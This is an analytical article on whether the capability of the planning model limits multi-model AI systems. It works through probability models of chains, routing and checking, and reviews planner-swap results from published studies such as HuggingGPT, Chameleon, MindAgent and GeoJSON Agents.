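# How the planning model's capability affects systems of language models and tools

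## What a planner does and what is in dispute

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and many AI systems now use several of them on one task. One model, the planner, receives the user's request and decides what steps are needed, in what order, and which model or tool does each one. The steps are carried out by other models, called workers, and by software tools such as a search engine or a calculator. Some workers specialize in one kind of task, such as mathematics or code. Papers also call the planner an orchestrator, controller, manager or conductor.

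Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* describes a central model that breaks a task into pieces, delegates them and combines the results. The model works out the pieces from each request, whereas in an older software pipeline a programmer fixes them in advance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of reorganising a large body of code, where nobody can list the files to change before working out which parts depend on which.

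The dispute is over how good the planner has to be. Strong specialists might do well under a mediocre planner, or a mediocre planner might hold the whole system to its own level. Some builders have designed their systems on the first assumption and others on the second.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks which of two retailers carries more debt relative to its profits, and whether the gap has widened over three years. The planner splits the question into steps: find three annual reports for each company, take the debt and operating profit from each report, compute six ratios, and compare them. Work on the two companies can run in parallel, but the ratios can't be computed until the figures are in. The planner sends written instructions for the reading to two workers with access to a database of company filings, and sends the arithmetic to a tool that runs code. If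 one worker returns figures in thousands and the other in millions, a planner that checks the results catches the mismatch, because one retailer seems to owe a thousand times as much as the other, and sends the work back. Then it writes the answer.

Now suppose one retailer owns its shops and the other rents them. If the planner doesn't specify whether "debt" includes the rent the second company has committed to pay, one worker may count leases and the other may not. The comparison would then be wrong even though both workers copied correct numbers from correct documents. A more capable worker might point out the ambiguity, but only if its input shows that another worker is handling a second company.

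Runs in the research literature follow the same pattern. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, describes a single agent, meaning one model working in a loop with tools, doing financial research. The agent searched the news, then the filings, then spent several more turns on a search that stayed too narrow. A planner with three workers instead assigned one the regulatory news, another the filings and the third the effect on operations, then merged their results. The study's planners could direct their workers for at most five rounds.

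### The planner's five jobs

The retailer example contains five separate jobs, and a model can be good at some of them and poor at others.

Decomposition means splitting a task into pieces. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) represents the result as a graph of subtasks written in plain language, with arrows showing which subtasks must wait for others. Splitting a task can do harm. One task that Kim and colleagues used, from a Minecraft-like game, was to craft a wall from six blocks of stone. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. The planner's team assigned the recipe lookup to one worker, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instant and every worker could already see the inventory.

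Routing means choosing which worker gets each piece of the task. In *E³-Orch* (2026), the planner uses a profile of each worker's abilities, cost and tools. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) prompts the planner to read a description of every agent, review the work so far and pick the agent best suited to act next. Both planners judge workers by written summaries, so even a good planner can choose the wrong worker if a summary is poor.

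The planner then writes the workers' instructions, and designs differ a good deal in how much they leave the worker to decide. The planner prompt in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) requires a plan that leaves the worker "ZERO judgment calls". The plan must specify the exact tool, the exact inputs, and what to do if a step fails. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lets workers make small decisions but shows them only their instruction and the output of earlier steps, not the user's original request. In the retailer example, nothing shown to such a worker would indicate that its debt figure had to match another worker's.

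Checking means examining returned results before anything else relies on them. In the centralised systems of Kim and colleagues, the planner cross-checks its workers' reasoning before it merges their answers. *Verification-Aware Planning* assigns checking to separate verifiers. Finally, combining means assembling the pieces into one answer. In *E³-Orch*, this step also includes deciding whether to start another round or stop.

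Not every system gives all five jobs to one model. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* moves routing from the planner to a separate matcher, so that developers can change the pool of workers without retraining the planner. Differences in what the planner does make results hard to compare across papers. A finding that the planner hardly matters is much stronger if the planner also does the checking and combining than if it only lists subtasks.

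### Splitting a task and passing it on

A planner can also hand the entire task to a stronger model. Anthropic's guide treats this as a different pattern, in which a model sorts requests and forwards each one whole, such as easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large one. This can save a lot of money, and it requires no decomposition, almost no instructions, and no combining of results.

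Confusing the two patterns would make most of the evidence on weak planners unreliable. If a small model forwards every request, word for word, to a far stronger worker, the system will score about as well as the worker does alone. One could then truthfully report that a small planner directs a much stronger worker with no loss of quality, even though the small model has done no planning. A small model that forwards only the hard questions has shown that it can recognise them. That skill is useful, but much more limited than working out which six numbers settle an argument about debt.

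Two checks help show whether a planner splits requests or only forwards them. The first is to see whether each worker received a copy of the user's request or a piece of it. The second is to compare the system with its strongest worker on its own. If the two perform equally well, the arrangement may have added nothing. A better result from the system means the arrangement helped, though the gain may come from extra attempts or better tools as well as from planning. Many systems split some requests and forward others, so an average over all requests doesn't show which practice produced the score.

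### What "general capability" measures

A model's general capability is usually measured with a composite score, the average of its results on many tests. Kim and colleagues use the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, and fill in estimates for several models that the firm had not fully covered. In their table, the index is the unweighted mean of eight tests, covering reasoning over long documents, expert-written exam questions, broad academic knowledge, graduate-level science, competition mathematics, general programming, scientific programming and instruction following. None of these tests requires a model to divide a job among other models.

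An average also depends on which tests it includes. In the same table, Gemini 2.5 Flash averages 58 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages 55, but Flash leads only because it scores 78 on competition mathematics and Sonnet scores 37. Without that test, Sonnet averages about 57 and Flash about 56. The mathematics test therefore determines which of the two counts as the "more capable" planner, though it is unclear whether skill at competition mathematics helps a model plan a comparison of two retailers.

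Kim and colleagues also tried a measure closer to the tasks themselves. They averaged each model's solo scores (its success rates when working alone with the same tools) over six benchmarks that require many steps and the use of tools. Across models, this average had a correlation of 0.45 with the Intelligence Index, so either measure accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in the other. Three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, all have an index of 75, but working alone on a web-research benchmark they solved 45, 36 and 34 per cent of the tasks. The benchmark has only a hundred tasks, so a gap of eleven points can arise by chance, and this comparison deserves less weight than the correlation.

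Even a good solo score is an imperfect guide to how well a model plans for others. A model working alone plans and executes at once, so it can fill in what a vague plan leaves out. A planner has to write complete instructions, because the worker may have no other information. Most comparisons can still offer only composite scores, which are available for nearly every well-known model. These scores are best read as a rough ranking, which is more reliable when models differ widely in capability than when they are close.

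### Three rival hypotheses

One view is that **the planner limits how well the whole system can perform**. Every worker acts on the planner's interpretation of the request, so if the planner misreads it, the results will be wrong however well the workers do their tasks. On this view, a better planner should improve the system whichever workers it uses, and money spent on better workers under a weak planner is largely wasted.

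The opposite view is that **the worker limits how well the system performs**, because most plans are obvious. Almost any current model can see that comparing two companies means looking up both, and the hard part is finding the right line in a 200-page filing. If so, a better worker should improve results a lot, and a better planner only a little.

According to the third hypothesis, **the planner matters only up to a threshold**. It has to understand the request, divide it sensibly and write instructions that a worker can follow. The system fails if the planner can't do this, but further capability adds little once it can. The threshold presumably depends on the task, and is low for two retailers and much higher for a complicated codebase. This hypothesis is the easiest of the three to believe, but also the easiest to fit to any result, because someone can always claim that the threshold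 lies just outside the tested range.

The most direct test is a planner swap, which replaces the planner and leaves workers, tools and prompts unchanged, so that any change in score is due to the planner. But a test needs several planners, spread over a wide range of capability, to tell the three hypotheses apart. With only two planners, if both are above a threshold, the score will stay flat, as it would if the worker set the limit. If the threshold lies between them, the score will jump, which looks like proof of the first hypothesis. Keeping the prompts unchanged is also a problem, because wording that suits one model may hamper another. Kim and colleagues list the lack of model-specific prompts among their study's limitations.

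A planner swap also doesn't show how the planners would perform with other workers. Testing that requires a crossed experiment, which pairs each of several planners with each of several workers. The simplest version uses a strong and a weak planner and a strong and a weak worker, giving four combinations. This design can reveal an interaction, where the gain from a better worker depends on which planner directs it. If a strong worker helps only under a strong planner, the question of which matters more has no single answer. The results should also include both models' solo scores, to show whether any team did better than a model working alone.

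All of this assumes that agents follow the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that agents can drift from a good plan or carry out a bad one. With one generic set-up, only 22 to 45 per cent of its runs kept the structure of the declared plan. Where drift is common, replacing the planner can make little difference to the results because the agents don't follow its plans.

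### Why the answer matters

The dispute matters partly because a team costs more to run than a single model. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a centrally planned team took about 28 turns on average, while a single agent took about 7. Developers who want the benefits of a team at a tolerable price have to decide where to save money. *Verification-Aware Planning* uses a small model, GPT-4o mini, for the workers, on the grounds that each piece is simple once the planner has defined it. The opposite choice is to put a small planner in charge of expensive specialists. If the planner's capability limits how well the whole team performs, saving on the workers is sound, but a small planner would limit what the expensive specialists can contribute.

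The answer also bears on an older argument about what advanced AI will look like. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Eric Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that general intelligence could be a property of a whole system of "comprehensive AI services", rather than of the single agent with its own goals that people commonly imagine. Each component of the system would perform a bounded task, and for some that task would be coordinating the others. Part of the attraction is safety, since developers can test and constrain a component with a narrow job more easily than an agent that does everything.

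Whether the system needs a generally capable model depends on what coordination requires. If coordination is one more narrow skill, no part of the system has to be general. But the coordinator must itself be generally capable if it has to understand any request, know enough about every field to split up a problem in it, and recognise wrong answers.

Drexler's later essay *Orchestrating Intelligence* has support for both readings. Drexler expects large models to take on the coordinating role, as specialists in comprehension, context and high-level reasoning. He also holds that a model specialised in orchestration could direct enormous resources while "in itself having minimal capabilities". These claims are compatible if understanding can be separated from knowledge. Drexler writes that the coordinator needs wisdom about what to ask and can leave encyclopedic knowledge to others. He therefore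 proposes, as a safety measure, filtering what the coordinator learns in training and giving it selective access to outside sources. This works only if a planner that knows little can still plan well. A composite score that averages knowledge tests with reasoning tests is a poor way to check that.

Drexler's proposal would still be viable with a broadly capable coordinator. He argued in 2019 that a system with broad knowledge can have a bounded task, and gave the example of a translation system that draws on knowledge of the whole world but only translates. A planner could likewise be broadly capable and only plan. But the claim that all the parts can stay narrow would no longer hold, and developers would have to make the most capable part safe by limiting what it does, since they could no longer limit its capabilities.

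## What simple probability models predict

Simple probability models can show what would have to be true for a weak planner to succeed, but they can't measure how good real planners are. The models below cover a sequence of steps that must all succeed, the choice of one worker for a whole task, and a check on a result before the system uses it. The probabilities in the examples are invented unless they come from a named study.

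### A chain in which every step must succeed

Suppose a planner divides a task into n steps. Let d be the chance that the plan is sound, r the chance that the planner sends a given step to a suitable worker, and w the chance that a suitable worker gets the step right. The chance that the whole task succeeds is then

S = d(rw)ⁿ

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. It also assumes that all steps are equally hard, that a step always fails if it goes to the wrong worker, and that errors are never repaired.

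With five steps, small improvements in each part have quite different effects:

| What improves | d | r | w | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Worker | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Plan | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Plan and routing | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Everything | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A better worker helps more than a better plan because w enters the formula five times and d only once. But r also enters five times, so a planner that improves at both planning and routing adds 19 points, compared with 12 for a better worker. With twenty steps, the baseline falls to 0.12. A better plan alone raises it to 0.13, and better routing as well raises it to 0.29. The planner's effect therefore depends on how many decisions it makes during the task.

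The chain also lets us state precisely how the planner limits the system. A perfect worker would raise the baseline only to 0.70, because the planner would still make errors. The worker limits the system too, since a perfect planner would raise the baseline only to 0.77.

The planner also chooses the number of steps. If it splits the same task into eight steps, S falls from 0.54 to 0.40 unless the smaller pieces are easier. To keep S at 0.54, the worker's success rate per step has to rise from 0.95 to about 0.987. Giving a worker an instant recipe lookup as a separate step, as in the Minecraft example, is unlikely to raise the rate that much.

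### Why a better planner makes a better worker worth more

Because the terms multiply, improving the planner raises the value of improving the worker, and vice versa. Raising w from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 12 points with the baseline planner and 17 points with the planner that has d = r = 0.99.

In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) models wages and production with the same multiplication. He defines a worker's skill as the average share of a product's value that remains after the worker does one task. Expected output is proportional to all the workers' skills multiplied together. A firm whose other workers are highly skilled therefore gains the most from one more skilled worker and will pay the most for one, so skilled workers end up at the same firms. By analogy, developers who already have a strong planner should be willing to pay the most for strong specialists.

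The theory assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs don't add up to a good one. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* contrasts such work with "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers equal one excellent worker. Language models can sometimes turn the first kind of job into the second, since running a mediocre worker twice is cheap. Kremer also notes that complementarity can reverse when one worker is a backup for another, as with two pilots in a cockpit, and it is then best to pair the strongest worker with the weakest.

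A variant of the theory covers work done in stages, where workers can spot a faulty item and stop. The most skilled workers then belong at the later stages, because a mistake there wastes more of the earlier work. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure before he added the face and hands. A planner both drafts the plan and combines the results. By analogy, a strong model should combine the results, but a weaker one could draft the plan if a bad plan is caught before the workers act on it.

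The chain model predicts that the better worker raises S by about 23 per cent under either planner, but that the gain in percentage points depends on the planner. An experiment that tests each worker with each planner could therefore find an interaction between the two when it reports gains in percentage points, but not when it reports ratios.

### Choosing between two workers

Suppose the planner passes the whole task to one of two workers. Worker A solves 60 per cent of tasks, worker B solves 50 per cent, and at least one of them solves 75 per cent. Both therefore solve the same 35 per cent of tasks (60 + 50 − 75), only A solves 25 per cent, and only B solves 15 per cent. The planner's choice matters for the 40 per cent that exactly one worker would solve. If it picks correctly on those tasks with probability q, the system solves 35 + 40q per cent of all tasks.

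A planner that chooses by coin toss scores 55, which is worse than A alone. The planner needs q above 0.625 to beat A, because 0.625 is A's share of the contested tasks (25 out of 40). A planner that always chooses A reaches exactly 0.625 without reading the requests. A perfect selector would score 75.

The planner needs a higher q to improve results when one worker is much stronger than the other. If A solves 80 per cent of tasks, B solves 50 per cent and at least one of them solves 85 per cent, the planner needs q above 0.875 to gain anything, and can gain at most five percentage points. A weak planner then does better to send tasks to A by default, and it can improve on that default by recognising only some of the exceptions. In the original example, a planner that recognises a third of the tasks that only B can solve, and sends everything else to A, scores 65 per cent.

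*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) proves that, in general, a perfect selector's advantage over the best single model equals the chance that this model fails while another succeeds, which is 15 per cent in the example. The paper also shows that a real selector may fall short of this advantage, however capable it is, because it has to choose before it sees any answers and the request may not contain enough information to show which model will succeed.

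In their tests of eight small models on four benchmarks, a perfect selector would have gained 10 to 31 points over the best single model. The strongest trained router usable in practice recovered between 7.5 and 14.4 per cent of that gain. The same share for workers A and B would raise the score from 60 to between 61 and 62, which corresponds to a q of 0.65 to 0.68. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), a larger comparison covering 33 models and 21 datasets, also found that several recent routers, some of them commercial, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

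*The Capability Frontier* (2026) corrects earlier estimates of the perfect selector's score for the "optimizer's curse". The highest of several noisy averages tends to belong to a model that scored well partly by luck, so it overstates what that model can do.

### A scaling law that assumes a perfect selector

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, for how models improve as they grow. In *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted one to pools of models. They measured how well 71 openly available models predicted a fixed set of texts, using a measure called loss, where lower is better. For each text, they credited a pool with the lowest loss any of its models achieved. This requires a perfect selector that chooses after seeing the results, and the paper states that no working system could do this.

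The fitted law has the form L = AP^(−α) + L∞, where P is the total number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the models) and L∞ is the value that the loss L approaches as P grows. The exponent α is about 0.35 for both single models and pools. L∞ is 2.21 for single models and 1.25 for pools, but both values are extrapolations, and the single-model curve was fitted to only 12 models.

Under this rule, adding a model to the pool can never hurt, because adding a value to a set can't raise its minimum. But adding a model can hurt when a real planner does the choosing. For example, adding worker B to worker A lowers the score from 60 to 55 if the planner chooses at random. The law has no term for the planner's capability, so it can't show whether a weak planner would be good enough. It also measures how well models predict text rather than whether they succeed at tasks.

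Its comparison of pairs is more useful. Pairs of models from the same family had a floor of 2.23, no better than a single model, while pairs from different families had a floor of 2.04. This fits the selection model, in which a second worker helps only if it succeeds where the first fails.

### Checking with one retry

A planner can also help by checking finished work. Suppose a worker succeeds with probability w, and the planner accepts correct work with probability a and rejects wrong work with probability b. After a rejection, the worker tries once more, independently of the first attempt, and the planner accepts the second result whether or not it is correct.

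The first attempt is correct and passes the check with probability wa. The planner rejects the first attempt with probability w(1−a) + (1−w)b, and the retry then succeeds with probability w. The system's success rate is therefore

S = wa + w[w(1−a) + (1−w)b]

Without checking, it would be w. Subtracting w leaves

gain = w(1−w)b − w(1−w)(1−a) = w(1−w)(a + b − 1)

The term with b is the chance that the planner rejects wrong work and the retry fixes it. The term with 1−a is the chance that the planner rejects correct work and the retry gets a wrong result. Checking helps only if a + b exceeds 1, meaning the planner is more likely to reject wrong work than correct work. The planner can meet this condition without being able to do the work itself.

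If the worker succeeds on 60 per cent of tasks (w = 0.6) and the planner accepts 90 per cent of correct results (a = 0.9) and rejects 70 per cent of wrong ones (b = 0.7), checking raises the success rate to about 74 per cent. The worker makes a second attempt on about a third of tasks. A planner with a = 0.6 and b = 0.3 would instead lower the success rate by about two points. If the worker already succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the better of these planners adds about five points. Once the worker succeeds more than half the time, further improvement in the worker makes checking less valuable, so planner and worker are substitutes here, whereas in the chain they are complements.

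The two models can also be combined. If the same checker examines every step of the baseline chain, w rises from 0.95 to about 0.98, and the whole chain's probability of success rises from 0.54 to 0.62.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that more retries raise the success rate, but never above the checker's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct. In the example with w = 0.6 and the better checker, that limit is 82 per cent.

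A model's general capability does not reliably predict a and b. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models as solvers and checkers on nine benchmarks. Checking helped least when a model judged its own answers and most when it judged answers from a different model family. Models that solved the problems better were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, though slightly less likely to accept them from other families. A strong planner that checks workers built on the same model may therefore miss more errors than its benchmark scores suggest.

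The chance of catching an error also depends heavily on how visible it is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged 91 per cent of explicit tool errors but only 59 per cent of plausible but wrong values. In the retailer comparison, a debt figure that leaves out leases is harder to catch than a mix-up of units.

### When a weak planner could suffice

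A weak planner could direct strong specialists if the task divides into parts in an obvious way, so that d is close to 1 even for a modest model. *Multi²* (2026) describes a system of this sort, in which one model sets sub-goals and another carries them out. Faulty sub-goals accounted for only 2 of its 54 failures on familiar tasks, so the second model limited performance. If only 70 per cent of plans are sound (d = 0.7), the system can't succeed more than 70 per cent of the time, however strong its specialists are, unless something replaces the bad plans.

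Routing must also be easy, or be handled by something other than the planner, such as fixed rules or a separate matcher. It would be easy if the pool had one reliable default worker and a few clear exceptions. A planner could learn those exceptions from past results without understanding the subject matter, which is one reason to expect that training for the role might compensate for a small model's limited knowledge.

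If the planner also checks results, recognising a wrong result must be easier than producing a right one. Software tests and sums that have to balance can make it easier. In the experiments by Lu, Teehan and colleagues, checking improved results more in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. A weak planner is therefore more likely to work well when it directs code specialists than when it directs experts whose claims it can't test.

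### What the models leave out

Real errors are not independent. Iyengar reports that the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition mathematics problems in 27 per cent of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on 96 per cent of them. The ten-attempt success rate estimated from the model's record on each problem was 61 per cent, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

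The same effect weakens the retry model. If a worker succeeds with probability 0.9 on half its tasks and 0.3 on the other half, its average success rate is still 0.6, but the gain from checking falls from 14 points to 9. Extra checkers may not help much either, since a third of the wrong answers on another mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight model judges.

Errors also affect later steps. Wang and colleagues treat the chain only as a baseline, and cite an experiment in which inserting wrong earlier outputs into a model's history made its later answers less accurate. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, suggests that long runs fail faster than a constant error rate would predict because agents rarely detect and undo early mistakes.

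Recovering from errors makes a long run more likely to succeed. Wang and colleagues give an illustrative model in which each step has a 3 per cent chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5 per cent chance of causing failure at each step. About a tenth of runs survive a hundred steps if nothing corrects the errors. If each step also has a 25 per cent chance of correcting an existing error, about six in ten survive. A planner that notices trouble, even late, can therefore be more useful than one whose first plan is slightly better.

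The chain also treats w as a property of the worker alone, although it depends on the planner's instructions too. Failures caused by poor instructions can therefore be counted as the worker's, and a worker that fills gaps in its instructions makes the planner look better than it is.

Finally, many planners revise their plans as they work. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026) describes systems in which the planner uses the evidence gathered so far to set a new goal and action in each round. The checking formula covers the simplest case of replanning, with d in place of w. Suppose a planner accepts 90 per cent of its good plans, rejects 70 per cent of its bad ones and replaces each rejected plan once. If 60 per cent of its first plans are good, replanning raises that to 74 per cent, while a planner that starts at 90 per cent gains only five points. Replanning could therefore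 narrow the gap between weak and strong planners, but only if the weak planner can recognise a bad plan. A model that has misread a request may well misread it again.

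## Experiments that change only the planner

The probability models don't establish how much real planners differ. The simplest way to find out is to replace the planner and change nothing else, but published comparisons rarely do this. In several, the replaced model also does some of the workers' jobs, and in others the researchers remove the planner instead of replacing it. All the planners in this section were prompted to plan, without training for the role.

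### Scoring the plans themselves

*HuggingGPT* (2023), an early system, uses a language model as a planner that directs specialist models on Hugging Face, a public library of machine-learning models. The planner splits a request into subtasks and specifies each one's task type, inputs and the subtasks that must finish first. For each subtask, software finds the specialists that match the task type and shortlists the most downloaded. The planner picks one from the shortlist, the specialist runs, and the planner writes the answer from the results.

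The researchers first scored plans without running them, checking only whether the planner had named the right types of task and ignoring the inputs. For requests that needed a single task, GPT-4 wrote the reference answers, so these scores measure agreement with GPT-4 rather than correctness. Human experts wrote the reference plans for 46 requests that were more complex.

| Planner | Single task, agreement with GPT-4 (%) | Tasks in sequence, agreement with experts (%) | Branching tasks, agreement with experts (%) |
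|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 24 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53 | 18 | 21 |
| GPT-4 | – | 41 | 58 |

Alpaca and Vicuna are small open models of the time. Each of the last two columns is based on only about two dozen plans, but the ranking is the same everywhere and the gaps are large. The low absolute scores are harder to interpret, because a plan that differs from the expert's might still work.

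The gaps also depend on the prompt. When the examples in the prompt covered only two types of task, GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by about 11 points on branching requests. With examples of ten types, the lead fell to 3 points. On single tasks, it fell from 22 points to 15. GPT-4 probably wrote the reference plans for this test too, which would raise its scores, but that can't explain why its lead shrank. The stronger model seems to have led partly because it needed less explanation of the task. Comparing planners with a prompt that explains little will therefore show a larger gap than comparing them with a good prompt.

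### From better plans to better results

Human judges then rated complete runs on 130 requests, using the larger 13B versions of the open models. They considered 32 per cent of Alpaca's plans rational, 58 per cent of Vicuna's and 78 per cent of GPT-3.5's. The system resolved 7 per cent of requests with Alpaca, 16 per cent with Vicuna and 63 per cent with GPT-3.5. *HuggingGPT* presents these results as evidence that such a system needs a powerful model in control.

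That conclusion holds for the controlling model as a whole, but the plans account for only part of the difference. GPT-3.5 resolved about 80 requests for every 100 rational plans, and Vicuna about 27. If Vicuna's rational plans had led to success as often as GPT-3.5's, it would have resolved about 47 per cent of requests instead of 16. By this rough estimate, planning explains 16 points of the 47-point gap between them. The other 31 points arose later, when the same model had to choose specialists, fill in a format that the software could read, and write the answer. (The estimate assumes that a request with an irrational plan always fails, and that one model's rational plans are as good as another's.)

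*Chameleon* (2023) reports results for both ChatGPT and GPT-4, so it can seem to answer the same question. Its planner writes an ordered list of modules to run, such as an image captioner, a web search, a table lookup or a Python program. The researchers tested it on ScienceQA, which contains school science questions, many with pictures, and on TabMWP, which contains mathematics problems about tables. They also reported each model's accuracy when it reasoned step by step without the other tools and, for TabMWP, when it only wrote and ran a program.

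| Model | ScienceQA, reasoning only (%) | ScienceQA, full system (%) | TabMWP, reasoning only (%) | TabMWP, program only (%) | TabMWP, full system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 78.3 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 89.5 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4 | 84.0 | 86.5 | 90.8 | 96.9 | 98.8 |

GPT-4 leads by 6.6 points on ScienceQA with the full system and by 5.7 points without the tools, so most of its lead does not come from directing them. On TabMWP, adding the tools shrinks the lead from 8.8 points to 5.5. This may be because a Python program does the arithmetic equally well for either model, or only because GPT-4's score was already near the maximum and had little room to rise.

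This comparison also doesn't isolate the planner's effect. Several of the modules are prompts to an OpenAI language model, including those that recall background knowledge, write programs and write out the solution. *Chameleon* names one base model for each system, so GPT-4 may have run these modules as well as chosen them.

On ScienceQA, ChatGPT chose web search for 3 per cent of questions and GPT-4 chose it for 11 per cent. GPT-4 consistently paired the search with the module that writes search queries, as the tool descriptions suggested, but ChatGPT did not. *Chameleon* attributes ChatGPT's choices largely to the examples in its prompt.

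If a plan breaks the rules about which modules must come last, the software discards it and runs a standard sequence, which limits the harm a bad planner could do. On ScienceQA that sequence is the same step-by-step reasoning with which ChatGPT scored 78.3 per cent. A planner whose every plan broke the rules would therefore have lowered the ChatGPT system's score by less than two points. In the chain model, a weak planner limits the whole system's performance unless something replaces its bad plans, and here a few lines of ordinary code replace them. This fallback also makes the planner look unimportant in any comparison of scores.

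### Workers that never make a mistake

In *MindAgent* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2023), the workers are characters in a game that carries out every valid command exactly, so they add no errors of their own. A language model runs a virtual kitchen where orders keep arriving and expire if nobody fills them. At each step the model, called the dispatcher, tells each character to go to a place, pick something up, put it down, switch on a tool, or wait. The score is the share of orders completed in time, averaged over five rates of incoming orders.

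On one of the game's twelve levels, four models took the dispatcher's role with identical prompts:

| Dispatcher | 2 characters | 3 characters | 4 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Claude 2 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the four dispatchers completed no orders, even at the slowest pace. Extra characters helped GPT-4 and Claude 2 on this level but not the other two. These results are consistent with a capability threshold that the weaker models fall below, but the zeros don't show what those models lacked. The software extracts commands from the dispatcher's text by matching patterns and rejects any that the game can't execute, so a model that understood the kitchen but phrased its commands badly would also have scored zero.

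Both planners were above the threshold, but GPT-4 scored about twice as high as Claude 2. Two models are too few to show whether the benefit would level off with more capable planners. The scores are also somewhat unsteady, since each is an average of three episodes, and Gong and colleagues give GPT-4's result with two characters as 0.76 elsewhere in the paper.

In another test, the researchers removed the game's error messages, and GPT-4's score fell from 0.76 to 0.31, which is what Claude 2 scored with the messages. Replays showed GPT-4 repeating the same mistakes and getting stuck for long stretches. Removing the messages therefore lowered the score by about as much as replacing GPT-4 with Claude 2. The effects of the planner's ability and the information it gets are hard to separate, because a planner can only correct errors that it receives information about.

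### The same worker under two planners

*GeoJSON Agents* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to changing only the planner. Its system answers requests about geographical data, such as where the areas within 500 metres of a café overlap with those within 500 metres of a bus stop. The planner splits the request into subtasks and sends them to the worker one at a time. After reading each result, the planner either moves on or has the worker try again. In one version the worker chooses from 40 ready-made functions, and in the other it writes Python code.

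The test set has 70 tasks, and a system could try each one up to five times. One success was enough. The table gives the number of tasks solved:

| Worker | No planner | GPT-4o mini as planner | GPT-4o as planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, functions | 9 | 54 | 57 |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 28 | 66 | 68 |
| GPT-4o, functions | 32 | not reported | 60 |
| GPT-4o, code | 41 | not reported | 68 |

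With GPT-4o mini as the worker, the better planner solved three more tasks in the functions version and two more in the code version. Differences this small can easily be due to chance. Even if the better planner gained three tasks and lost none, chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, a quarter of the time. The code version also had little room for improvement, since the smaller planner left only four tasks unsolved.

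Allowing five attempts also hides part of the planner's effect, because a plan that fails once and then works counts the same as one that works immediately. The stronger planner reduced the average number of rounds needed from 2.43 to 2.19 with functions and from 1.65 to 1.37 with code. This reduction matters more when each round costs money or an action can't be repeated safely.

In the functions version, upgrading the worker reduced the number of rounds far more than upgrading the planner did, though both upgrades raised the score equally. With GPT-4o as the planner, replacing the worker with GPT-4o cut the average from 2.19 rounds to 1.27, and the system solved three more tasks. In the code version, the same replacement solved no more tasks and hardly changed the number of rounds.

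One failed run in the functions version shows why a better planner might not have helped. The user wanted a map of population density in Pennsylvania's counties. The planner correctly told the worker to calculate the density, but the worker called a function meant for something else. The planner revised its plan, but the run still failed. In the code version, a planner built on the same model first had the worker inspect the data to find which columns held land area and population, then told it to calculate the density. Luo and colleagues attribute half of the ten failures in the functions version to calls to the wrong function.

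The table does not include the smaller model planning for the larger one, so the results do not show whether a weak planner can direct a stronger worker. They show only that a small planner can direct an equally small worker nearly as well as a larger planner can, on tasks of this kind and with several attempts allowed.

### Taking the planner away

The results in the first column of the table seem to be much stronger evidence for planning. With functions, GPT-4o mini solved 9 tasks without a planner and 54 with a copy of itself as planner. With code, the number rose from 28 to 66. The worker has to stay the same in such comparisons, as it does here, because comparing GPT-4o mini alone with the full GPT-4o system would count the benefit of a better worker as a benefit of planning.

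On this evidence, having a planner helps a great deal but having a better one adds little, as the threshold hypothesis predicts. However, removing the planner from this system also removes the checking and the instructions to try again, so the drop in performance reflects the loss of those functions as well as the loss of planning.

Results on the easiest tasks suggest that the planner's jobs other than splitting tasks matter a lot. Forty of the 70 tasks break down into only one or two steps, such as measuring a length or converting coordinates, so splitting them can hardly help. Yet GPT-4o mini with functions solved 7 of the 40 alone and 34 with a copy of itself as planner. Most of that improvement must come from clearer instructions, checking and repeating, or something in the set-up that put a worker without a planner at a disadvantage.

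The functions version shows signs of such a handicap. Its worker prompt allows only one function call per step, which suits a worker that receives small subtasks. Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini in the ordinary chat interface, where it could run its own code on the uploaded files and had the same five attempts. It solved 24 tasks there, compared with 9 when it had functions and no planner. The system with the small planner solved 45 more tasks than the worker with functions alone, but only 30 more than the chat interface, although the chat interface also had different tools. The code version looks less distorted, since its worker solved 28 tasks without a planner.

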